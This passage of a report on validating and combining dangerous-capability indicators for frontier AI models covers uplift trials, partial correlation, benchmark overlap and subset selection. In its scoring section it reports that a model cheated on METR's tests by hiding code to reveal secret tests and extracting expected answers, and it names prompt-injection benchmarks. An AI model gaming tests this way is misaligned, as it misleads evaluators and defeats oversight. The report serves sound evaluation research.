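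No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The newest uplift trial, a small one from November, is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning the reconstruction of a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection describes its own laboratory trials as being at an early stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two older laboratory trials, both from 2025, with only 8 and 10 participants. Neither showed clear uplift. Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that users with basic university training may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge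 the answers.

In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the trial's co-authors proposes running similar trials about every six months to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so a trial for each release isn't realistic. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year but cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on the benchmark LAB-Bench. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial gives a worrying result. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to run the trial before release, because it can't tighten safeguards afterward.

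A laboratory trial is still a proxy. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their reasoning may be wrong, but it is a reason not to treat an uplift ratio as a ratio of risks.

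### Adding something beyond general capability

An indicator can predict a more direct measure of a dangerous capability because generally capable models tend to score well on both. To check whether the indicator adds information beyond general capability, evaluators can use partial correlation, which is the correlation between two scores after removing what a third score, here general capability, predicts about each.

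For example, the biology and capture-the-flag scores of the five invented models from the first section have a correlation of 0.84, which might suggest that biology scores help predict hacking ability. The evaluator can use the science score as a rough measure of general capability, and fit one straight line that predicts biology from science and another that predicts capture-the-flag from science. A model's residual on each of these two tests is its actual score minus its predicted score.

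| Model | Biology residual | Capture-the-flag residual |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | +10.8 |
| B | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| C | +5.0 | −12.0 |
| D | −8.5 | −14.4 |
| E | +3.0 | +17.2 |

The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of residuals. The products of the paired residuals sum to 76, and the squared residuals in the two columns sum to 127.5 and 766.4, so the partial correlation is 76/√(127.5 × 766.4), or about 0.24. Most of the original 0.84 came from general capability. With five models, the remaining 0.24 could easily be noise.

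A straight line fits the capture-the-flag scores badly (it predicts a score below zero for model A). Using ranks instead doesn't help here, because the models rank in the same order on science and capture-the-flag, so every capture-the-flag residual is zero. When a score follows general capability this closely, an evaluator has to test other models to learn more.

This check grew out of a concern in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The researchers computed one capability score per model from 12 benchmarks of general capability, using the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation). This component accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and models' scores on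 each safety benchmark.

MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, had a correlation of 62.1 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these "alignment" measures were much like additional capability tests. However, Ren and colleagues used plain correlations, which measure how much a benchmark overlaps with capability but not whether the rest of its score predicts anything. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

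In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents to see what their scores measure beyond general capability, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers measured general capability by combining two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then converted all scores to ranks, removed what capability rank predicted, and correlated the residuals with results on outside tests.

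The capability measure had a correlation of +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a test of ordinary customer-service tasks. After adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough data had a clear relation to it, and the strongest relation was only 0.23 in absolute value. The strongest adjusted relation overall was +0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to trick them. Because both tests score compliance with harmful requests, Wang and colleagues treat this result as evidence that they measure the same behaviour, not that either measures safety in general. The interval around +0.72 is also wide, from +0.17 to +0.97.

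The audit also shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to be negatively correlated, at −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even the full audit could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so its null results don't rule out moderate ones. The audit concerns safe behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, and it describes its analysis as exploratory. Evaluators can still use its method, but they need more models than they usually have.

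A good reply to this line of criticism is that a dangerous capability may itself be mostly general capability, in which case a valid proxy ought to correlate strongly with general benchmarks. Suppose that general capability accounts for 80 percent of the variation in models' ability to write exploits, and specialised skill accounts for the other 20 percent. A test that perfectly measured only general capability would have a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with the ability to write exploits. After adjusting for general capability, the partial correlation would be undefined because no variation in the test score would remain. If the test were slightly noisy, the partial correlation would be roughly zero. Neither result would justify discarding the test as invalid.

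A weak partial correlation suggests that a cheaper general benchmark would work as well as the indicator, at least for models like those in the sample. It would not work as well for a model with special training in biology, or for one whose developer had removed hazardous material from its training data. An evaluator who expects to test such models needs an indicator that responds to the specialised 20 percent.

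Defining general capability is a harder problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two formal approaches. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores through a few hidden abilities. Applied to language models, these tend to produce a dominant "ability" that is a stand-in for the model's size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size but ignore measurement error, so their estimates fit the particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns combines the two in a model where size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities determine the scores with some error.

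On results from a public leaderboard, this combined model fitted better than the latent factor models and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling laws, which makes it useful for deciding what to adjust for. But the test measured how well benchmarks predict other benchmarks, and a model could do that well without any connection to real harm.

### Separating current models

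An evaluator can check for saturation by comparing the gap between two models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If two models score 95 and 97 percent on a 100-question test, the gap is 2 points and its 95 percent margin of error is roughly 5, so the scores don't reliably separate the models. Scores of 60 and 75 percent do, because the gap is 15 points and the margin is about 13. The highest attainable score may also be below 100 percent. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 90 percent.

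A rule-out test can stop being useful even before models approach its maximum score. Once a model passes the chosen level, the test can no longer show that it lacks the dangerous capability. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the model passed nearly all the levels that Anthropic had set on automated AI research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in this area. This did not establish that the model had the ability, because a model can do the prerequisite tasks without being able to do the whole job. But the tasks could no longer inform the decision, so Anthropic relied on the judgement of staff, including a survey of 18 people.

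There are good reasons to move from automated tasks to staff judgement. Researchers who work with a model every day can see whether it chooses sensible experiments, notices its own mistakes and stays useful over several weeks. An automated task of a few hours may not capture any of that. Staff judgement also has no maximum score for a model to reach.

This evidence still has serious weaknesses. With a sample of only eighteen people, up to 15 percent of all staff could have disagreed even if the sample had been random and everyone in it had said that the model could not replace a researcher. That calculation also assumes independent answers, but colleagues share tools, projects and opinions. The respondents work for Anthropic, which wants to release the model, and outsiders can't reproduce their impressions the way they can rerun a benchmark.

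In the laboratory trial, people with access to the models came to think them less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. A survey taken early, or one that included people who had barely used the models, would therefore have overstated how helpful they were. Developers who rely on surveys should ask people with weeks of experience about specific tasks the model did or failed to do. They should also fix the questions and the threshold before anyone has seen the model. With those precautions, a survey is reasonable evidence for an urgent decision, but it would be a poor permanent replacement for tests that outsiders can repeat.

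### Checking the scoring

Evaluators can look for contamination, a model's exposure to the test questions during training, by rewriting the questions without changing their difficulty, for instance by paraphrasing them or changing the names. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes shifted scores drastically. A large drop can come from contamination or just from sensitivity to wording, but either way the original score overstates what the model can do in an unfamiliar setting.

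Faulty items are questions with a wrong answer key or with instructions that make the right answer impossible to find. Human annotators make such errors in most large sets. Checking every item takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with those that the best models fail, because wrong keys on these items do the most to hide high capability.

The formula for the score can also be at fault. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the sessions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be

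2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Wang and colleagues found that this program would outscore five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe sessions, would give the program only 0.5. Calculating the score of a no-skill strategy takes a few minutes and would expose this kind of fault in most tests.

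Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is harder to deal with. METR (2026) ran into it when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

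| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 percent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given; beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Transformer, a publication on AI, noted in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. If a developer set an alert threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the scoring rule would determine whether the model crossed it.

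None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with long programming projects it never carried out. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

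METR published all three numbers, and other evaluators should do the same whenever the treatment of cheating could change a decision. If they have time, they can also close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions influences how often models cheat. The cheating itself is also worth recording, since a model that can find and exploit flaws in a test environment may be able to do so elsewhere.

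### When to retire an indicator

The clearest sign that a test is no longer useful for ruling out a dangerous capability in frontier models is that successive models all exceed its rule-out level, while closer assessments keep finding that they lack the capability. The test may still be useful for screening smaller models, so it need not be discarded.

If the best model's remaining errors are mostly on faulty items, repairing the answer key may be enough to show whether any difficulty is left. If scores drop sharply on reworded questions, the evaluator needs new private questions. If a cheap general benchmark predicts a closer measure of the dangerous capability as well as the specialised test does across many kinds of model, the specialised test isn't worth its running costs. An indicator that repeatedly disagrees with a closer measure should no longer influence decisions, even if its scores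 still separate models well.

When models score near the top of a test, evaluators usually replace it with a harder version. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, replaced multiple-choice answers with open ones and often required models to find information or work from files. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model. This left some room to measure improvement again, but a harder test isn't necessarily a closer proxy for the harm, so the new version has to go through the same checks as the old one. Evaluators can connect the old trend to the new one by running both versions on several models.

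Developers should write down the conditions for retiring an indicator before they test a new model. Otherwise they can dismiss the indicator as outdated when a model exceeds its alert threshold. The first model to exceed the threshold should get the closer assessment it was meant to trigger, whether or not the developer then retires the indicator.

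## Measuring overlap between indicators and choosing a subset

Four indicators may provide much less than four independent pieces of evidence, even if an evaluator has checked each one separately. If three are hacking tests that always rank models in the same order, the second and third cost money and add little information. The evaluator can measure this overlap from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each indicator, before choosing which indicators to run on the next model.

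### From correlations to effective signals

Suppose an evaluator has three cyber tests and one biology test, with these correlations:

| | Cyber 1 | Cyber 2 | Cyber 3 | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cyber 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cyber 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from six with four tests to 66 with twelve. Comparing pairs can also be misleading, because several tests together may predict another one well even if none does alone. Principal component analysis avoids both problems by describing the whole table at once.

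The evaluator first standardises the scores by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the four have a total variance of 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, until there are as many components as tests.

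In the example, the first component gives each cyber test a weight of 0.56 and the biology test 0.26. Its variance is 2.94, or 73 percent of the total. The second component is almost entirely the biology score and accounts for another 22 percent. The last two describe small differences between scores on the cyber tests and together account for 5 percent.

Effective dimensionality condenses these variances into one number, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single component has all the variance, and 4 if four components share it equally. With standardised scores, the evaluator can skip the components and use the correlation table:

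D = k² / (sum of all squared entries in the table),

where k is the number of indicators. Here the four 1s on the diagonal contribute 4, the six entries of 0.9 contribute 4.86 and the six entries of 0.3 contribute 0.54. The total is 9.4, so D = 16/9.4, or 1.7. The four tests carry about 1.7 effective signals.

D measures how evenly the variation is spread, not how much information the tests provide. Adding a fourth cyber test with the same correlations would lower D to 1.62, even though an extra test can't remove information. Dropping two of the three cyber tests would raise it to 1.83. Evaluators should therefore use D to detect overlap rather than try to maximize it.

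### Overlap on public leaderboards

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, used effective dimensionality to audit 22 benchmarks in eight domains, with more than 8,400 model evaluations. They also analyzed six of the benchmarks together, using scores for 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. When Sha and Zhao repeated the calculation on seven groups of models, such as one developer's models or models of similar size, the results ranged from 1.5 to 2.2.

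The clearest overlap was between BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects. Their rank correlation was 0.96. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions precisely, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

The leaderboard's average counted BBH and MMLU-Pro as two separate tests, so whatever they both measure was counted twice. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights to see how much the weighting mattered. The leading model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were kept close to equal, the leader still changed in 12 percent of draws. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

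For safety purposes, giving every capable model a closer look matters more than identifying which one ranks first. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Positions changed more further down, where 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A threshold in the middle of the ranking could therefore flag quite different models depending on which tests the evaluator included.

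The number of topics a benchmark covers is a poor guide to how many signals it provides. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of only 1.5 when each question counts as an indicator. BigCodeBench consists entirely of practical programming tasks and has an effective dimensionality of 29. Within BigCodeBench, the figure was about 18 for 100 tasks that use a single programming library and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. An evaluator who adds a chemistry section to a biology test may therefore get little new information if both sections ask for the same kind of recall.

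Sha and Zhao warn that effective dimensionality is a screening statistic, not a count of a model's separate abilities. It comes out too high on pass-or-fail data, and their correction roughly halves it. For BigCodeBench, only eight components were larger than randomly shuffled data would produce, and only the first one or two appeared reliably when they split the models into halves. The result also depends on how many models are included. BigCodeBench's effective dimensionality was 29 with 153 models but 7 with 10. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for some values, such as 6.8 for MMLU-Pro in one place and between 20 and 27 in another. A low value is a good reason to look for duplicates, but it would be unwise to retire a test based on that alone.

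### One large component, and what might explain it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but it gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also reports a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category, but later swaps the two figures. The original order is more plausible, because two coding tests would normally agree more than a coding test and a mathematics test. It would be worth recomputing the medians from Epoch's data before relying on the difference. Some pairs have only five models in common, so a difference of 0.11 may not mean much anyway.

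Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on similar data for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, explained about half the variance. The second was barely larger than one that random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well on agent tasks and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness". He had to fill in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

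Other studies found that the largest component explains a bigger share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 percent for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. These results are not fully independent, because both studies use scores from the same leaderboard operator, Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but only for 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a coding test, so two benchmarks can be almost uncorrelated even when one component dominates.

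In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that capability can be measured on a single dimension. They found that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, but acknowledge that one model can be better at coding while another is better at understanding images.

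A component can only reflect differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which instead rates tasks by their demands on 18 predefined abilities, points out that factor analysis misses any capability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators most want warning of skills that no model has yet. In Meta's cyber tests, for example, none of the four models took over a practice machine, so that indicator had no variance and no defined correlation with anything. Choosing indicators by their statistics alone would eliminate it, although it was the closest to the harm.

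Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. These abilities improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all.

Benchmark scores may rise together because they depend on a shared underlying ability, or because developers improve many skills at once. The scores look much the same in both cases until a developer trains a model for one skill. The model should then get better at everything if the ability is shared, including dangerous tasks that nobody trained it to do, but otherwise improve at little besides that skill. A general benchmark is a much safer screen for dangerous capabilities in the first case, because in the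 second it works only while developers keep improving everything at once.

Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, although such training might still generalise well. Physical AI, meaning models that interpret real scenes and guide robots, provides some further evidence. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) ranked 51 models on four benchmarks, and a small Tencent model with specialised training came sixth, ahead of many far larger models. However, Burnham also notes that early language models beat specialised systems at many tasks after learning only to predict ordinary web text. The truth is probably a mixture that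 may vary between skills.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what was in the training data. Developers could test more directly by scoring a model on all their indicators before and after training it for one skill. If training on ordinary programming raised exploit-writing scores as much as programming scores, a programming benchmark would be a reasonable screen for exploit-writing ability.

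### How the choice of models changes the correlations

Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same age, but newer models are better at both. Four old models score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30) on the two tests, and four new models score 50 points higher on each. The correlation between the tests is 0 within each generation but 0.96 across all eight models.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations may be lower simply because those models are closer together.

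A correlation can even change sign when it is computed within one generation of models instead of across generations. Suppose the evaluator above had tested only the four models with unequal scores, (20, 30), (30, 20), (70, 80) and (80, 70). The correlation across all four is 0.92, but within each generation it is −1 because the model that scores higher on one test scores lower on the other.

Sha and Zhao found a similar reversal between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. The rank correlation was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known ones. They attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes. However, adjusting for size within the subset left the correlation almost unchanged, so the choice of models or how they were trained probably contributed too. Evaluators should measure overlap on models like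 those they expect to test, and report which models they used.

One way to correct for age is to fit a line that predicts each standardised score from the release date, and then analyse the residuals. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Correcting for release date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, just short of the 15-point fall that Zhu had specified in advance. The factor remained dominant. Kearns had earlier corrected for model size in a similar way, which lowered the average correlation on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used dates because developers mostly don't publish the sizes of frontier models.

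Another way is to correct for general capability, using the partial correlation described in the previous section. An evaluator can calculate it directly from three ordinary correlations:

r(A, B given G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²)),

where A and B are the two indicators and G is a measure of general capability. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.73, Epoch's median, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with G. The partial correlation is (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.25. Most of what looked like overlap between the two indicators was general capability.

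The measure of general capability should come from tests outside the set that the evaluator is analysing. Otherwise it will include whatever specific skill those tests share. Navasardyan and Davtyan took theirs from nine general language and vision benchmarks and used it to adjust 12 physical-AI benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The effect varied greatly from pair to pair:

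| Pair of benchmarks | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench both test whether a model can point to a place in an image. Their scores stayed correlated after adjusting for general capability, so the two benchmarks are probably close to duplicates. Scores on ERQA (reasoning about robot tasks) and EmbSpatial (judging spatial relations) were correlated mainly because capable models did well on both, so one of these two may be enough, except for specialised models.

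Adjusting for release date is not always better, because it removes newer models' real gains in capability along with the distortion. Unadjusted correlations among recent models are better for judging whether a second test would change the ranking of ordinary new models. Adjusted correlations are more useful for finding out why two tests agree, and for predicting whether they would still agree on a model with unusual training.

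Correlations also require many models to have taken both tests, which is rare when a test is expensive or private. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, proposes a method that avoids this requirement. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, then counts how many features two benchmarks both activate. The harder MATH test activated about 63 percent of the features that GSM8K (school arithmetic) activated, but GSM8K activated only 10 percent of MATH's. A correlation is symmetrical, so it can't show that one test largely contains another.

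Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in features had a correlation of 0.68 with the correlation in scores, and 0.76 after controlling for general ability. That is high enough to help choose which tests to compare first. But measuring feature overlap requires access to a model's internals, and two questions can activate the same features without testing the same skill.

### Choosing a subset one indicator at a time

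Once the overlap is known, the evaluator can build a set of indicators with a greedy procedure, which adds the best next indicator at each step without looking further ahead. The evaluator first selects the indicator most relevant to the threat model among those that have passed the validity checks. For each remaining candidate, the evaluator then calculates the share of its variance that the selected indicators can't predict. This share is 1 − R², where R² comes from regressing the candidate on the selected indicators. The evaluator multiplies this share by the candidate's relevance, adds the candidate with the highest product, and repeats the calculation until the budget runs out.

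For the three cyber tests and the biology test, with equal relevance, the order is as follows:

| Step | Indicator added | Share of its variance that is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First cyber test | 1.00 |
| 2 | Biology test | 0.91 |
| 3 | Second cyber test | 0.19 |
| 4 | Third cyber test | 0.15 |

With a budget for two tests, the evaluator would run one of each kind. But if the threat model is a cyberattack and experts rate the biology test only a tenth as relevant, its product is 0.09. The evaluator would then add the second cyber test, at 0.19, before the biology test.

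It is better to reserve part of the budget for the measure closest to the harm, such as a laboratory uplift trial, and apply the procedure to the cheaper indicators. Dividing each product by the price of the test would almost always exclude such a trial, because it is expensive.

Navasardyan and Davtyan used a similar rule, but multiplied new information by how widely a benchmark spreads models apart. They didn't add the two because a high value on one could then make up for a low value on the other, and a benchmark that fails on either isn't worth running. By this measure, their first four picks retained 78.5 percent of the total value of all 12 benchmarks. Where2Place had the second-widest spread, after RefSpatial-Bench, which was picked first. But Where2Place was picked fifth because the first four picks together predicted 78 percent of its variance.

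They also measured how much leaving duplicates in an average distorts the ranking. When they merged Where2Place with RefSpatial-Bench, and EmbSpatial with CV-Bench, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model built for robots, fell nine places, and GPT-4o rose nine.

The procedure favors noisy tests, which can ruin the result. If a test gave random scores, the other tests could not predict them, so all of its variance would count as new. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that their most distinctive benchmarks may simply be noisy, and they had no repeated runs to check this. Evaluators can check by running each test twice. The correlation between the two runs estimates the share of variance that is not random, and subtracting R² from it leaves the share that is both new and real. The other benchmarks predicted 32 percent of RealWorldQA's variance, so 68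 percent looked new. If two runs of RealWorldQA had a correlation of 0.9, 58 percent would be both new and real, compared with only 18 percent if the correlation were 0.5.

Small samples cause the opposite error, because a regression with many predictors and few models can appear to explain much more than it does. By the eleventh step, with only 27 models, the regression seemed to explain 95 percent of the variance in ERQA. When Navasardyan and Davtyan instead predicted each model's ERQA score from a regression fitted without that model, the figure fell to 71 percent. Predicting models that were left out of the fit takes little extra work and gives a more realistic estimate.

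Where possible, the evaluator should judge a subset by how well it predicts a measure closer to the harm, rather than by how well it reproduces the ranking from the full set of tests. Sha and Zhao tried every group of four benchmarks from the six on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The best group put about 97 percent of pairs of models in the same order as the full average, and the worst about 88 percent. But the best group contained both BBH and MMLU-Pro, the near-duplicates. The full average counted their shared content twice, so a subset chosen to match it had to do the same.

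As a rule of thumb, Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs of benchmarks with a correlation above 0.9 and adding a new benchmark only if its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7. The 0.9 threshold is reasonable, but 0.7 seems too strict for unadjusted scores, because the median pair in Epoch's data already has a correlation of 0.73. That threshold would exclude most new benchmarks, including some that respond to a specific danger.

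### When the greedy choice fails

Adding the best indicator at each step doesn't always produce the best set. *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation* (Ghoroghi, Rezgui and Ghaemi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. The paper is about monitoring city traffic, but the mathematics applies to any set of noisy measurements.

Three channels each have a noise variance of 1. When the quantity of interest rises by one unit, channel 1 rises by 1, channel 2 by 0.9 and channel 3 not at all. The noise in channel 1 is independent of the noise in the other two, whose noise has a correlation of 0.99. Information here means the inverse of the variance of the best estimate, so more information gives a more precise estimate. The information from a single channel is its squared response divided by its noise variance, which is 1 for channel 1, 0.81 for channel 2 and 0 for channel 3.

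When limited to two channels, the greedy procedure takes channel 1 first. It then takes channel 2, which adds 0.81 units, because channel 3 would add nothing. The total is 1.81 units. Channels 2 and 3 together would provide 40.7 units, because channel 3 contains almost the same noise as channel 2 and none of the signal. Subtracting 0.99 times channel 3 from channel 2 leaves the signal intact and reduces the noise variance to 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, so the information is 0.9²/0.0199.

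In AI testing, channel 3 could be a control task. Suppose a hacking test runs on a scaffold that sometimes fails, and the evaluator adds a harmless task that uses the same tools but requires no hacking skill. On its own, the control task doesn't measure hacking ability, so a selection procedure would probably reject it. But if a model fails both tasks, the evaluator has reason to suspect the scaffold before concluding that the model can't hack.

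The example depends on an extremely high noise correlation. If the correlation were 0.5, channels 2 and 3 would provide only 1.08 units, and the greedy choice would be better. Channels 2 and 3 are better only when the correlation exceeds about 0.74. Controls are therefore most useful when the evaluator knows of a large, specific source of error that both tasks share.

With few candidates, the evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing every possible subset. Twelve indicators make only 495 groups of four, which a computer can check almost instantly. But the evaluator first has to estimate the noise correlations, which requires repeated runs. Correlations across different models' scores can't replace those runs because they mix noise with real differences in ability.

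### Reasons to keep overlapping indicators

Two tests of the same skill give a more precise result than one. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of two has an error of 3.5 points and the average of four has 2.5. This assumes the errors are independent, but tests that use the same scaffold will share some errors. *Qwen-Scope* gives lower variance as one good reason for redundancy within a benchmark. Extra precision is most valuable when a model scores close to an alert threshold.

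Overlapping tests can also expose gaming. Suppose a public test and a private one normally give scores within five points of each other, but a new model gets 90 on the public test and 65 on the private one. The model may well have seen the public questions during training. An evaluator who had dropped the private test as redundant would have missed the gap. This argument is plausible, but there seems to be little direct evidence on how well overlapping tests resist gaming.

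The best reason to keep both tests is that their scores may diverge on future models. Sha and Zhao point out that a high correlation may mean that two tests measure one capability, or that they measure two capabilities that happen to rise together in current models. They sorted the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suspect that the strongest models differ more in how developers trained them. Newer models have long overtaken these open models, but the result suggests that tests that seem redundant for average models may not be redundant at the frontier.

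The method of measuring overlap can also make a test look more redundant than it is. Zhu examined four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, such as office tasks and customer service. After the adjustment for release date, these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which suggests that they add nothing to the general score. Zhu then hid each one in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one explained an additional 4 percent or so of the variance in the hidden scores. The gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't drop a relevant test just because it has no factor of its own.

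When two tests overlap, a sensible compromise is to run the cheaper one on every model and the more expensive one at longer intervals, or whenever a model's training is unusual. The evaluator records both results but treats them as one piece of evidence while they agree. If they start to disagree, the evaluator first checks the scoring. If the scoring is sound, the tests no longer measure the same thing, and the evaluator needs to run both on every new model.

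## Building a composite score

A composite score combines several indicators into one number by a stated rule, so that an evaluator can plot each model's score over time or compare it with a limit. Statisticians have long built such scores to compare countries, and most of their methods also work for AI models. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the job into ten steps. An evaluator who has derived indicators from a threat model and measured their overlap has already taken several of them. The remaining steps turn the indicators into a score, and they involve choices that can change which model looks most dangerous.

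### Putting scores on a common scale

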